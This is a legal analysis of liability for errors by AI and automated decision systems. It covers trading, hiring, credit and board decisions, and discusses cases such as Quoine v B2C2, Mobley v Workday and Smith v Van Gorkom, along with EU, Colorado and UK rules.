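Singapore's highest court ruled on trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such situations, and sold ether for about 10 bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

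The court ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The programs did only what their programmers had set them to do, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. The programmer hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 was entitled to damages. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have applied the test of what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

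The majority's approach works less well for a system that learns from data, because its programmers may have no view about the deals it will make. A human sign-off makes the question easier, since a court can ask what the approver knew, but the law on mistakes could then favour a firm whose employees approve orders without checking them. Suppose the lender's purchasing system accepts an offer of laptops at $12 each instead of $1,200. If the employee who approves the order notices the error and says nothing, the seller can probably get out of the deal. If the employee approves it without looking, the lender has a somewhat better argument for keeping the laptops, although a court might decide that anyone would have noticed.

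### Should a firm answer for software as it does for staff?

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a company should be liable for its AI's mistakes as it is for its employees' mistakes. A company that hires human writers is liable for what they get wrong. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its writers even if the AI made more mistakes. Applied to lending, this rule would mean that the lender pays whenever its system does something that would have been a wrong if an employee had done it.

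Mayrhofer's version of enterprise liability is narrower. It covers decisions that people and AI systems make together, but the firm pays only if it broke its own duty of care. If a careful lender couldn't have prevented the error, the applicant bears the loss. Mayrhofer still sees an advantage in claims against the firm, because it is easier to identify than the individual employee.

One objection to Schneier's approach is that vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by a person, and it's hard to say what counts as a wrong by a machine. A court can ask whether a human who read 52,000 as 5,200 would have been careless, but that test is hard to apply to a score that combines thousands of variables, because no human would have made the decision that way.

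Another objection is that small firms can't inspect the systems they buy. Mayrhofer would expect more of wealthy market leaders than of small businesses, for which the same precaution is a heavier burden. That seems fair to small firms but less fair to their customers, who lose just as much. A small firm can still test a system without understanding how it works. Aesthetify could have asked its chatbot whether the doctors were specialists. A small lender can run a system on a few hundred old applications and look for obvious errors.

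Victims struggle most with proof, because they can't see how the system works, how the reviewer used it, or how the firm organised the review. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a breach of duty if the firms refused. But the proposal's introductory text suggested that it didn't cover harm from a human decision that merely took AI advice into account, because victims could trace the harm to a person. Mayrhofer objects that tracing the harm is easy compared with proving that someone was careless and that care would have changed the result. Proving those things is just as hard when a person has clicked "confirm". The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

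If the lender planted files with known errors in its officer's queue, the results would be the evidence an applicant needs. A lender that found its officer missing nine errors out of ten, and changed nothing, would struggle to persuade a court that it had been careful. Its lawyers might therefore advise against the test, unless courts start to treat failing to test as careless too.

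## When must the company that supplied the system pay?

A supplier rarely has to pay for a wrong business decision unless the decision was discriminatory or the supplier accepted the risk in its contract. Product liability rarely helps because it generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is usually the only harm a wrong business decision causes. In the leading case against a supplier, which concerns job applications and began in 2023, no court has yet decided whether the software treated anyone unfairly.

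### The jobs Derek Mobley didn't get

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. None of the companies hired him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

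American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. But these laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their traditional role in hiring to its software.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed this theory to go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In her view, liability depends on the function the employer delegates, regardless of whether a person or a program carries it out. She relied partly on a 1982 case in which a pension administrator was liable as the employer's agent for using life expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer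 a program that did the same calculations.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if the supplier weren't liable as an agent, it seems nobody would be.

The theory doesn't cover every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the program isn't an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had no facts to suggest it. Mobley's main remaining claims are that the software puts certain groups at a disadvantage, whatever Workday intended.

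### Does a sign-off protect the supplier?

Workday's main defence is that its customers' recruiters make the decisions. It said in 2025 that its software couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin replied that this wouldn't defeat the claim even if it were true. Mobley argues that the software participates in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. If it ranks older applicants lower, they compete on unequal terms even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

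An employer therefore can't protect its supplier just by having someone approve the results. The approver can still matter, though, because if a recruiter ignored the rankings and read every application, it would be much harder to prove that the software had caused a rejection.

A more technical objection is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, and employers can't see how Workday's rankings work, let alone direct them. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the law requires only that the employer has a right of control, even if it never uses it. Employers can switch features off, change their settings, audit the results, override individual decisions or cancel the contract. On this argument, the power to override the software helps to make the supplier an agent.

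Chang's answer seems right about the law, but it would also apply to a spreadsheet company, whose customers can cancel their subscriptions too. Workday differs because its software allegedly exercises some judgment about applicants, so the case may depend on how much judgment each feature actually exercises.

### What Mobley still has to prove

Two rulings in 2026 extended the case. In March, HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin had confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can sue over a hiring practice's unequal effects on older people. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have ruled the opposite, so Workday would have a serious argument on appeal.

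In June Lin let claims under California law go ahead, including for applicants who neither live nor want jobs in the state, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. Workday hadn't disputed that it designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters, HR Dive explains. Lin also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who says the software penalises patterns such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiff hadn't asked for permission to add it, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

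All these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may argue. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's software scored them, that it disadvantaged people like them, and that they lost a fair chance at a job as a result. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools assess only qualifications.

Chang notes that Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data doesn't contain ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

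Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications fail anyway, so finding failures in both groups is weak evidence about whether the software made failure more likely. A comparison of the two groups' rejection rates would be strong evidence. Lin is due to hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

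The plaintiffs won't have access to Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that another judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney–client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The ruling makes it safer for suppliers to test their systems, which is good, but it also lets them withhold the results from the people most affected. A lender that runs similar tests on its credit officer might ask its lawyers to organise them to get the same protection.

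### Could a declined borrower use the same argument?

Mobley's theory depends on the wording of employment statutes. American credit law is worded differently but could lead to a similar result. Its main regulation on discrimination defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A supplier whose system recommends "decline" to a lender hundreds of times a day arguably fits that definition.

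The borrower would still need evidence of discrimination. If the system misreads salaries equally often for everyone, discrimination law doesn't help. Since 2025, federal regulators have also been trying to stop credit law from allowing claims based on unequal effects.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may be more useful to a borrower with a misread salary. It lets people sue a company that compiles reports about them for lenders or employers if the company lacks reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, even if their only loss is financial. Job applicants are suing the hiring software company Eightfold AI over reports it allegedly compiled about them without their knowledge. HR Dive describes a claim that the company ranked people using unverified information from third parties.

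As with SCHUFA, much depends on who runs the system. A supplier that gathers information about the borrower and sends the lender a score could well be covered, but one that sells software for the lender to run on the borrower's payslips probably isn't.

None of this helps the lender recover its losses on bad loans, because discrimination and credit reporting laws protect the people a system assesses, not the lender.

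### Colorado divides the fault

Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, either the supplier of an AI system or the firm that deploys it can be liable if the system materially influences a decision that breaks the state's discrimination laws. If both contributed to the discrimination, the court divides the damages according to each company's share of the fault.

Suppose a court awards a declined borrower $50,000. It finds the supplier 60% at fault for training its system on biased data, and the lender 40% at fault for ignoring complaints about it. The supplier's share is $30,000 and the lender's is $20,000. The act doesn't make either company liable for the other's share, but existing law may.

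The supplier is liable only if the lender used the system in a way that the supplier "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This gives suppliers a reason to write narrow instructions. A supplier might say that its system is suitable only where a trained officer spends at least ten minutes on each file, and then argue that a lender allowing 72 seconds had misused it. But because the list uses "or", a use that fits any one of its terms meets this condition. If the supplier's advertisements promised that one officer could handle 400 files a day, the lender was using the system as advertised, and the supplier shouldn't be able to avoid liability by pointing to its instructions.

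The act also cancels any indemnity that would let a supplier or lender recover from the other the damages it owes for its own part in the discrimination. Without this rule, the company with more bargaining power could undo the court's division of fault. In the example, a supplier with a full indemnity from the lender would pay its $30,000 and then collect it from the lender, which would end up paying for the biased training data.

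An exception lets a supplier rely on its indemnity if the customer used the system in an unintended way and the supplier gave the customer the documents that the act requires. These include a statement of the system's intended uses and known limitations, a description of the kinds of data used to train it, and instructions for human review. Both companies can still buy insurance.

It isn't clear whether the ban also covers caps on liability. A cap doesn't make the lender repay anything, but it can leave the lender with a cost that the supplier caused. The act voids terms that have "the effect of" holding a company harmless for its own acts, and lenders' lawyers will probably argue that a very low cap has that effect.

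Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities apply only to discrimination. Liability for other errors, such as a misread salary or a batch of bad loans, depends on the parties' contract and the ordinary law.

### Europe's strict liability for software

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe already has strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. These are in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

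The new directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This includes AI systems. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's foreseeable uses and how its ability to keep learning might affect its safety. Manufacturers usually aren't liable for defects that appear after they sell a product, but a software supplier can be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

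An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it, as long as the claimant shows that it's likely. The supplier can try to rebut these presumptions.

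Under the directive, the supplier's liability to the victim also stays the same if a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to the damage. The supplier couldn't reduce the compensation because the person who signed off the system's output should have caught the error, though it might be able to recover part of the money from that person's employer.

The directive covers too few kinds of loss to help the declined borrower. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. According to the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own. A borrower who pays 2,000 euros in extra interest because of a misread salary therefore gets nothing under the directive. The lender can't claim either,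 because only individuals can.

Some business decisions do cause injuries. Suppose a health insurer's system wrongly predicts that a patient will be able to walk unaided after two weeks, an employee approves the end of the patient's care, and the patient falls at home and breaks a hip. The supplier can be liable for this kind of damage, but the patient would still have to show that the system was defective. A wrong prediction isn't enough to show that, because even a very good system will sometimes predict that a patient will recover sooner than they do.

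### Why losing money isn't enough

American law reaches much the same result through the economic loss rule, one version of which applies to disappointed buyers. In *East River Steamship* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the manufacturer of the ships' turbines, which had broken down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that this was a matter for contract law, since a buyer can negotiate a warranty and a price to match. A lender that buys a poor credit system is in a similar position.

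Another version of the rule applies to strangers. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's highest court rejected their claims in 2019 because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. It worried that there would be no sensible way to limit liability. That reasoning is less convincing for a loan application, because the system assesses one identifiable person at a time. A court could hold the supplier liable to declined applicants without making it compensate everyone they would have paid with the loan. But courts have been slow to make exceptions, and a declined applicant would be asking for a new one.

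The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled part of this gap. It would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates, including financial loss in countries such as France that have no special rule against such claims. A victim would still have had to show that the supplier or the deploying firm was at fault. Under certain conditions, the court would then have presumed that the fault caused the system's output, a link that is often the hardest part of the case for an outsider to prove.

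The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no foreseeable agreement. The withdrawal mattered more for business decisions than for accidents. Someone injured by defective software can still claim under the Product Liability Directive, but the declined borrower has to rely on national laws, which differ between countries and mostly predate AI.

### What the contract says

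The lender's best chance of recovering its losses on bad loans is a claim under its contract with the supplier. If the supplier promised that the system met a certain standard and it didn't, the lender can claim for breach of warranty without proving that anyone was careless.

In practice, suppliers promise little. Olga Mack reported in a 2025 article for Stanford Law School that 88% of AI suppliers cap their liability, and that only 17% of contracts commit the supplier to comply with all applicable laws. Her figures, from the contract analysis company TermScout, are based on contracts that may not represent what large banks negotiate, but they are consistent with the standard terms that suppliers publish. Those terms often provide the service "as is", exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and cap liability for other losses at about a year's fees. Suppliers of generative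 AI commonly offer indemnities, but these mainly cover claims that the system's output infringes copyright, which isn't much use to a lender.

Suppose the lender pays $120,000 a year for its system and loses $900,000 on loans that the system should have declined. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the lender can recover at most $120,000. If the contract also excludes indirect losses, the supplier will argue that the loan losses are indirect and that it owes nothing.

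There is a reasonable case for caps, because the supplier does not control how much the lender lends, how quickly its officer works, or whether anyone acts on early signs of trouble. If the supplier had to cover every loan its customers made, it would have to charge far more than $120,000. But a cap that applies whatever the supplier did also protects a supplier that never tested its system.

Contracts can also push responsibility back towards whoever signs off the decision. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and employment without human review. This is partly a safety measure, but it also lets the supplier say, when something goes wrong, that a person was supposed to check. A lender whose human review was only a token sign-off could have broken its contract as well as lost money.

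### The council that lost £1.3 million

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap on the supplier's liability. In *St Albans v ICL*, a British council bought software from the computer company ICL to administer a local tax. In 1989 a software error added nearly 3,000 people to the count of those who would pay. The council relied on that count, set the tax too low, and ran short of money.

ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. English law lets a company rely on such a limit in its standard terms only if the limit is reasonable. The trial judge found this one unreasonable, partly because ICL was insured for £50 million and the council had been in a weak bargaining position. He awarded the council about £1.3 million. In 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld his decision on the limit but reduced the damages, because the council had recovered some of the money from taxpayers the following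 year.

This is one of the closest precedents for the lender's bad loans. A system supplied a wrong figure, people at the council accepted it, and the loss was purely financial. But the council's error was obvious once someone found it, because there was a correct number of taxpayers to check the software's figure against. A borrower's chance of repaying can't be looked up, so the lender would have to show that the system was worse than the supplier had promised, not just that some borrowers defaulted. It would also have to show that a cap of a year's fees was unreasonable between two businesses that could have bargained over it, and English courts are often reluctant to release businesses from terms they agreed to.

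### The investor who sued over a trading system

A supplier's sales pitch can matter more than its contract. In 2019, Bloomberg reported on a dispute between Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, and the investment firm Tyndaris. Li had let Tyndaris manage $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed, with a system called K1. K1 predicted investors' mood from news and social media, and traded American stock futures based on its predictions. It lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

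Li's company stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million, accusing Tyndaris of exaggerating what K1 could do and of not testing it properly. Tyndaris denied misleading anyone and said it had never guaranteed that the strategy would make money. The High Court in London ruled on security for legal costs in 2020, but the parties settled before trial, so no court decided who was right.

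The case was mostly an ordinary dispute about what one businessman told another, although people often describe it as a test of who is liable when an algorithm loses money. This made it easier for Li because he didn't have to explain why K1 had made a particular trade. Under English law, a company that uses a false statement of fact to persuade someone to sign a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

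The lender could use the same law if the supplier's sales staff had said that the system worked well on borrowers like its own. If they said nothing about this, the lender would usually have no claim, because English law doesn't generally require a seller to volunteer its product's weaknesses. It is therefore worth asking the supplier in writing which borrowers it has tested the system on. Colorado's new law will help here, since it makes suppliers disclose known limitations without being asked. But because it covers only known limitations, it may also discourage suppliers from looking for others.

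The declined borrower isn't a party to any of these promises and usually can't enforce them.

### Washington argues over who should pay

Liability became part of the US debate about AI in the autumn of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability. Like Sacks, Bessent thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

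Existing laws don't clearly make the creators of AI systems liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes a looming conflict between the companies that design AI systems and the businesses that use them, since both influence what a system does. Few precedents establish who pays or how careful a developer has to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and that "no one could be liable under current law".

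Two proposals in Congress would put more of the liability on developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of them, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Because the bill is about hacking, it has little bearing on loan decisions.

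Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Neither proposal is law, and Trahan's seems unlikely to pass soon because it goes well beyond the existing laws that the administration prefers.

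For a declined borrower, the most important detail in any such law is whether "harm" includes losing money. If it doesn't, the borrower would be no better off than under the European directive, however strict the rule. The lender would also want to know who counts as the developer, because its supplier may have built the credit system on a general-purpose model from a much larger company. The supplier, though a developer to the lender, would then be that company's customer, and the company's terms probably cap what the supplier can recover from it.

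## What do directors and senior managers answer for?

Directors rarely have to repay money that their company lost by following an AI system's recommendation. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, courts mainly ask whether the directors informed themselves before deciding and whether they ignored clear warnings afterwards. British financial regulators can fine or ban a named senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. This matters to the lender with the bad loans because its supplier's contract probably leaves it with most of the loss.

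Delaware's courts leave most business decisions to directors under the business judgment rule. As RAM LLP's *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* explains, courts don't second-guess independent directors who had no personal interest in a decision and took due care. Judges look at how the directors reached the decision. If directors had to pay for every venture that failed, they would avoid sensible risks and few people would want the job.

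The protection applies only if directors first inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available to them. They lose it if they were grossly negligent in doing this, which means much worse than ordinary carelessness.

### The merger that took two hours

The best-known directors to lose this protection ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, told the board he had found a buyer at $55 a share. The law review note *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes how the directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying solely on what Van Gorkom told them.

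Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 price himself. Nobody asked how he had arrived at it, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. He signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held by three to two that a company's directors had been grossly negligent in approving its sale. They had a reasonable defence, since they knew the company well and its shares had been trading at about $37, below the sale price. But the court found that a price above the market doesn't show what a whole company is worth. The directors settled for $23.5 million, though insurers and the buyer's family paid nearly all of it.

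A board that approves an AI system's valuation without asking how the system produced it is in a similar position, because it does not know whether the valuation is sound.

In 1986 Delaware began letting a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and many large companies have adopted such a clause. Directors who repeated Trans Union's meeting today would probably pay nothing. The clause can't protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith or took an improper personal benefit.

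Senior officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter can also protect them against claims that shareholders bring directly, but not against claims brought on the company's behalf. The company bears the losses on bad loans, so a chief executive who adopted an untested credit system could still owe it money. However, someone would have to bring that claim, and boards seldom sue their own chief executives.

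### The accounts that eight people got wrong

Australia's leading case is closer to an everyday sign-off. Centro, which owned shopping centres, published accounts for 2007 that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. According to Mondaq's *The Centro decision*, the accounts also left out US$1.75 billion in guarantees. Staff had prepared the accounts, the auditors hadn't objected, and the directors approved them.

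In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that a company's chief executive, finance chief and six non-executive directors had all breached their duties. Directors can rely on staff and advisers for a great deal, but these directors had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what they already knew about the company. They knew, or should have known, about the company's debts, so a careful reading of the accounts would have revealed the mistake in them.

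The directors argued that they had been given too much to read. Middleton answered that a board can control the information it receives and take more time if there is a lot of it. This is an important difference from the credit officer, who has 72 seconds per file and can't change the quota.

The penalties were mild. The chief executive was fined A$30,000, the finance chief was banned from managing companies for two years, and the non-executives received no penalty beyond the finding against them. JWS's *The Centro decision* describes the ruling as possibly harsh on its facts but not new law, since directors have to make a declaration about the accounts and can't delegate that duty to management.

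No similar rule requires a board to approve each loan, or even each credit model. *Healey* is therefore a better guide to what directors must do with a document they sign than to which documents they must see. If an AI system drafts the accounts, directors still have to notice when it has left out a debt they know about.

### What counts as a warning sign?

Directors also have a duty of oversight after they approve something, which comes from the 1996 Delaware case *Caremark*. They can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Both count as bad faith, so a charter clause limiting directors' liability doesn't protect them. These claims are still very hard to win.

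*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though managers had received worrying test results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported in April that a trial involving Blue Bell's directors had just ended, and said they would probably win.

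Lending decisions are as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, so a board that never hears whether the lender's credit system complies with discrimination law would be taking a real risk. Christopher Bruner, a law professor, has suggested that the duty might eventually require some companies to use AI to monitor their own compliance.

Once a board receives reports, shareholders have to show that it ignored a "red flag". In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers over a door plug that came off a plane in flight. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws three conditions from the ruling. The warning must clearly point to illegality or impending damage to the company, it must be closely related to the harm that follows, and the directors must consciously ignore it. Regular reports of serious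 risks aren't enough by themselves.

By this standard, if the head of compliance reported in a memo that the system was unlawfully declining one ethnic group, and the board did nothing, the memo would be a red flag. A letter in which the supplier reported that its latest update misreads salaries might also be one. A newspaper article about biased algorithms is not a red flag for any particular lender, and neither is an approval rate of 99%.

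Rising losses probably wouldn't make directors liable. When Citigroup's shareholders sued over its enormous losses on subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge ruled in 2009 that the duty of oversight doesn't make directors liable for failing to predict business risk. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* describes a more recent suit against directors of an investment company who had approved a deal despite alleged red flags about the other side's principal. The company later wrote down much of its investment, but, as the title suggests, approving a deal that turns out badly isn't the same as acting in bad faith.

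Bank directors are more exposed when the problem is that the bank broke the law. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims In Shareholder Derivative Action* (2025) reports that a judge let most of a case over Regions Financial go ahead. The shareholders alleged that the bank had kept charging overdraft fees after warnings that they were unlawful. Officers can face such claims too, as in a September 2025 ruling on the drug company Teligent that Bonadurer describes in *Delaware court denies dismissal of Caremark oversight claims in Teligent case*.

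### Can directors rely on software as they rely on experts?

Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on "any other person" with suitable expertise whom the company chose with reasonable care. Legislators had accountants and bankers in mind, and legal scholars disagree about whether the protection can cover reliance on an AI system.

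On a narrow reading, an AI system can't count as an adviser, because software isn't a person. The distinction matters in practice because directors can question a banker about an assumption, and the banker has a reputation to lose and may be liable for bad advice. An AI system can produce a fluent answer to the same question that doesn't reflect how it actually arrived at the assumption, and its supplier has probably disclaimed liability.

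On a broader reading, the test is whether the directors chose their source carefully and had good reason to trust it. A company can test a credit model on thousands of old loans, which is better evidence of competence than most human experts can offer. Florian Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) is fairly permissive about delegation, as long as directors oversee how the company selects and uses the technology. The supplier is also a legal person, and the system's output might count as one of the company's records.

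The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because an officer usually presents the system's output to the board, and the law clearly covers directors who rely on an officer's report. But the judges in *Van Gorkom* held that reliance must be "good faith, not blind". Van Gorkom was an officer, and his presentation didn't protect the board because he knew so little about the deal. An officer who presents a system's recommendation without knowing how the system was tested would similarly give the board little protection.

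Directors who fall outside this protection aren't automatically liable. They can still argue that they took enough care.

### No ruling on AI yet

No reported decision seems to have settled whether directors breached their duties by relying on an AI system. The closest recent case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), is a contract dispute. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought a studio and might have owed its sellers up to $250 million more. Fortune (2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid paying.

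Krafton then dismissed the studio's three leading executives and took control. The judge found that this broke the purchase agreement, and she reinstated the studio's chief executive (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). She didn't decide whether asking a chatbot breached anyone's duty to Krafton. The case still shows that an executive's conversations with an AI system can end up as evidence.

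Investors have also sued companies whose algorithms performed badly, including the property company Zillow and the online lender Upstart. Those suits are about what executives told investors. A director can be careless about a system without making a false statement about it, so these suits also leave open whether a director is liable for that carelessness.

### Britain names the manager in advance

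Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to assign areas of responsibility to named people in advance, whereas Delaware's rules determine who is at fault after a loss. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he hadn't made sure that the bank properly checked its supplier's claims to be ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word about testing could be criticised in the same way.

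The regime fits some uses of AI better than others. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, describes a range of human roles, from using AI as a tool to merely observing it. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review considers the regime robust while AI only helps or advises. According to the review, the regime comes under growing pressure once AI prepares a decision and a human authorises it, because it may become hard to identify who was really responsible. TLT warns firms that having a person "in the loop" won't be enough, and that they will have to specify what that person does, what information they get and when they can intervene.

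The FCA nevertheless insists that using AI does not change who is responsible. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes David Geale, an FCA executive director, as telling a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. In November 2026 the regulator repeated that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their existing obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

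It is less clear what those managers have to do. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, including on governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Other lawyers expect enforcement anyway. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 firms.

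Meanwhile, the government is trying to make the regime less burdensome. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) says a July bill would remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities, the documents that set out what each senior manager is in charge of. Regulators could still require something similar under their own rules. If they didn't, it would be harder to establish who was in charge of an AI system, which AI is already making more difficult.

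### Who answers for the bad loans?

Suppose the lender's board adopted the credit system after a short demonstration by the supplier, and nobody asked whether the system had been tested on borrowers like the lender's own. The board was approving a process that would make 100,000 recommendations a year, based on 400 applications a day over 250 working days. The lender then loses $900,000 on bad loans.

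If the lender is a Delaware company, its shareholders could argue that the board was as uninformed as Trans Union's. But Trans Union's directors were selling the whole company, and a large lender's board could reasonably leave a $120,000 software contract to its managers. Even if the board was grossly negligent, a charter clause would probably protect the directors. The executive who recommended the system is a more realistic target, if the board or a court lets the claim go ahead.

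The board's position gets worse if it learns that something is wrong. If monthly reports show defaults at twice the rate the supplier predicted, carrying on may be foolish, but it is still a business risk. Shareholders have a much stronger case if the reports show that the lender is breaking the law by lending to people who plainly can't repay, and the board carries on because the loans are profitable.

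In Britain the FCA could act over the same loans without any shareholder suing. It requires lenders to assess whether borrowers can afford their repayments. A system that misreads salaries might prove that the lender failed to do this. A default alone doesn't, since people lose their jobs. The operations manager who set the quota may not be a senior manager under the regime, but the executive responsible for lending probably is. That executive would have to explain why 72 seconds seemed long enough to check whether someone could afford a loan.

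## Which division of liability gives the best incentives?

The lender and its supplier can both prevent errors, so the best rule gives each a reason to do so. But how a court divides the damages between them often matters less than how many victims claim, because neither company has much to lose if few do.

### The lowest total cost

Economists who study accidents usually look for the liability rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. They don't aim for zero harm, because preventing the last few accidents can cost more than the accidents themselves.

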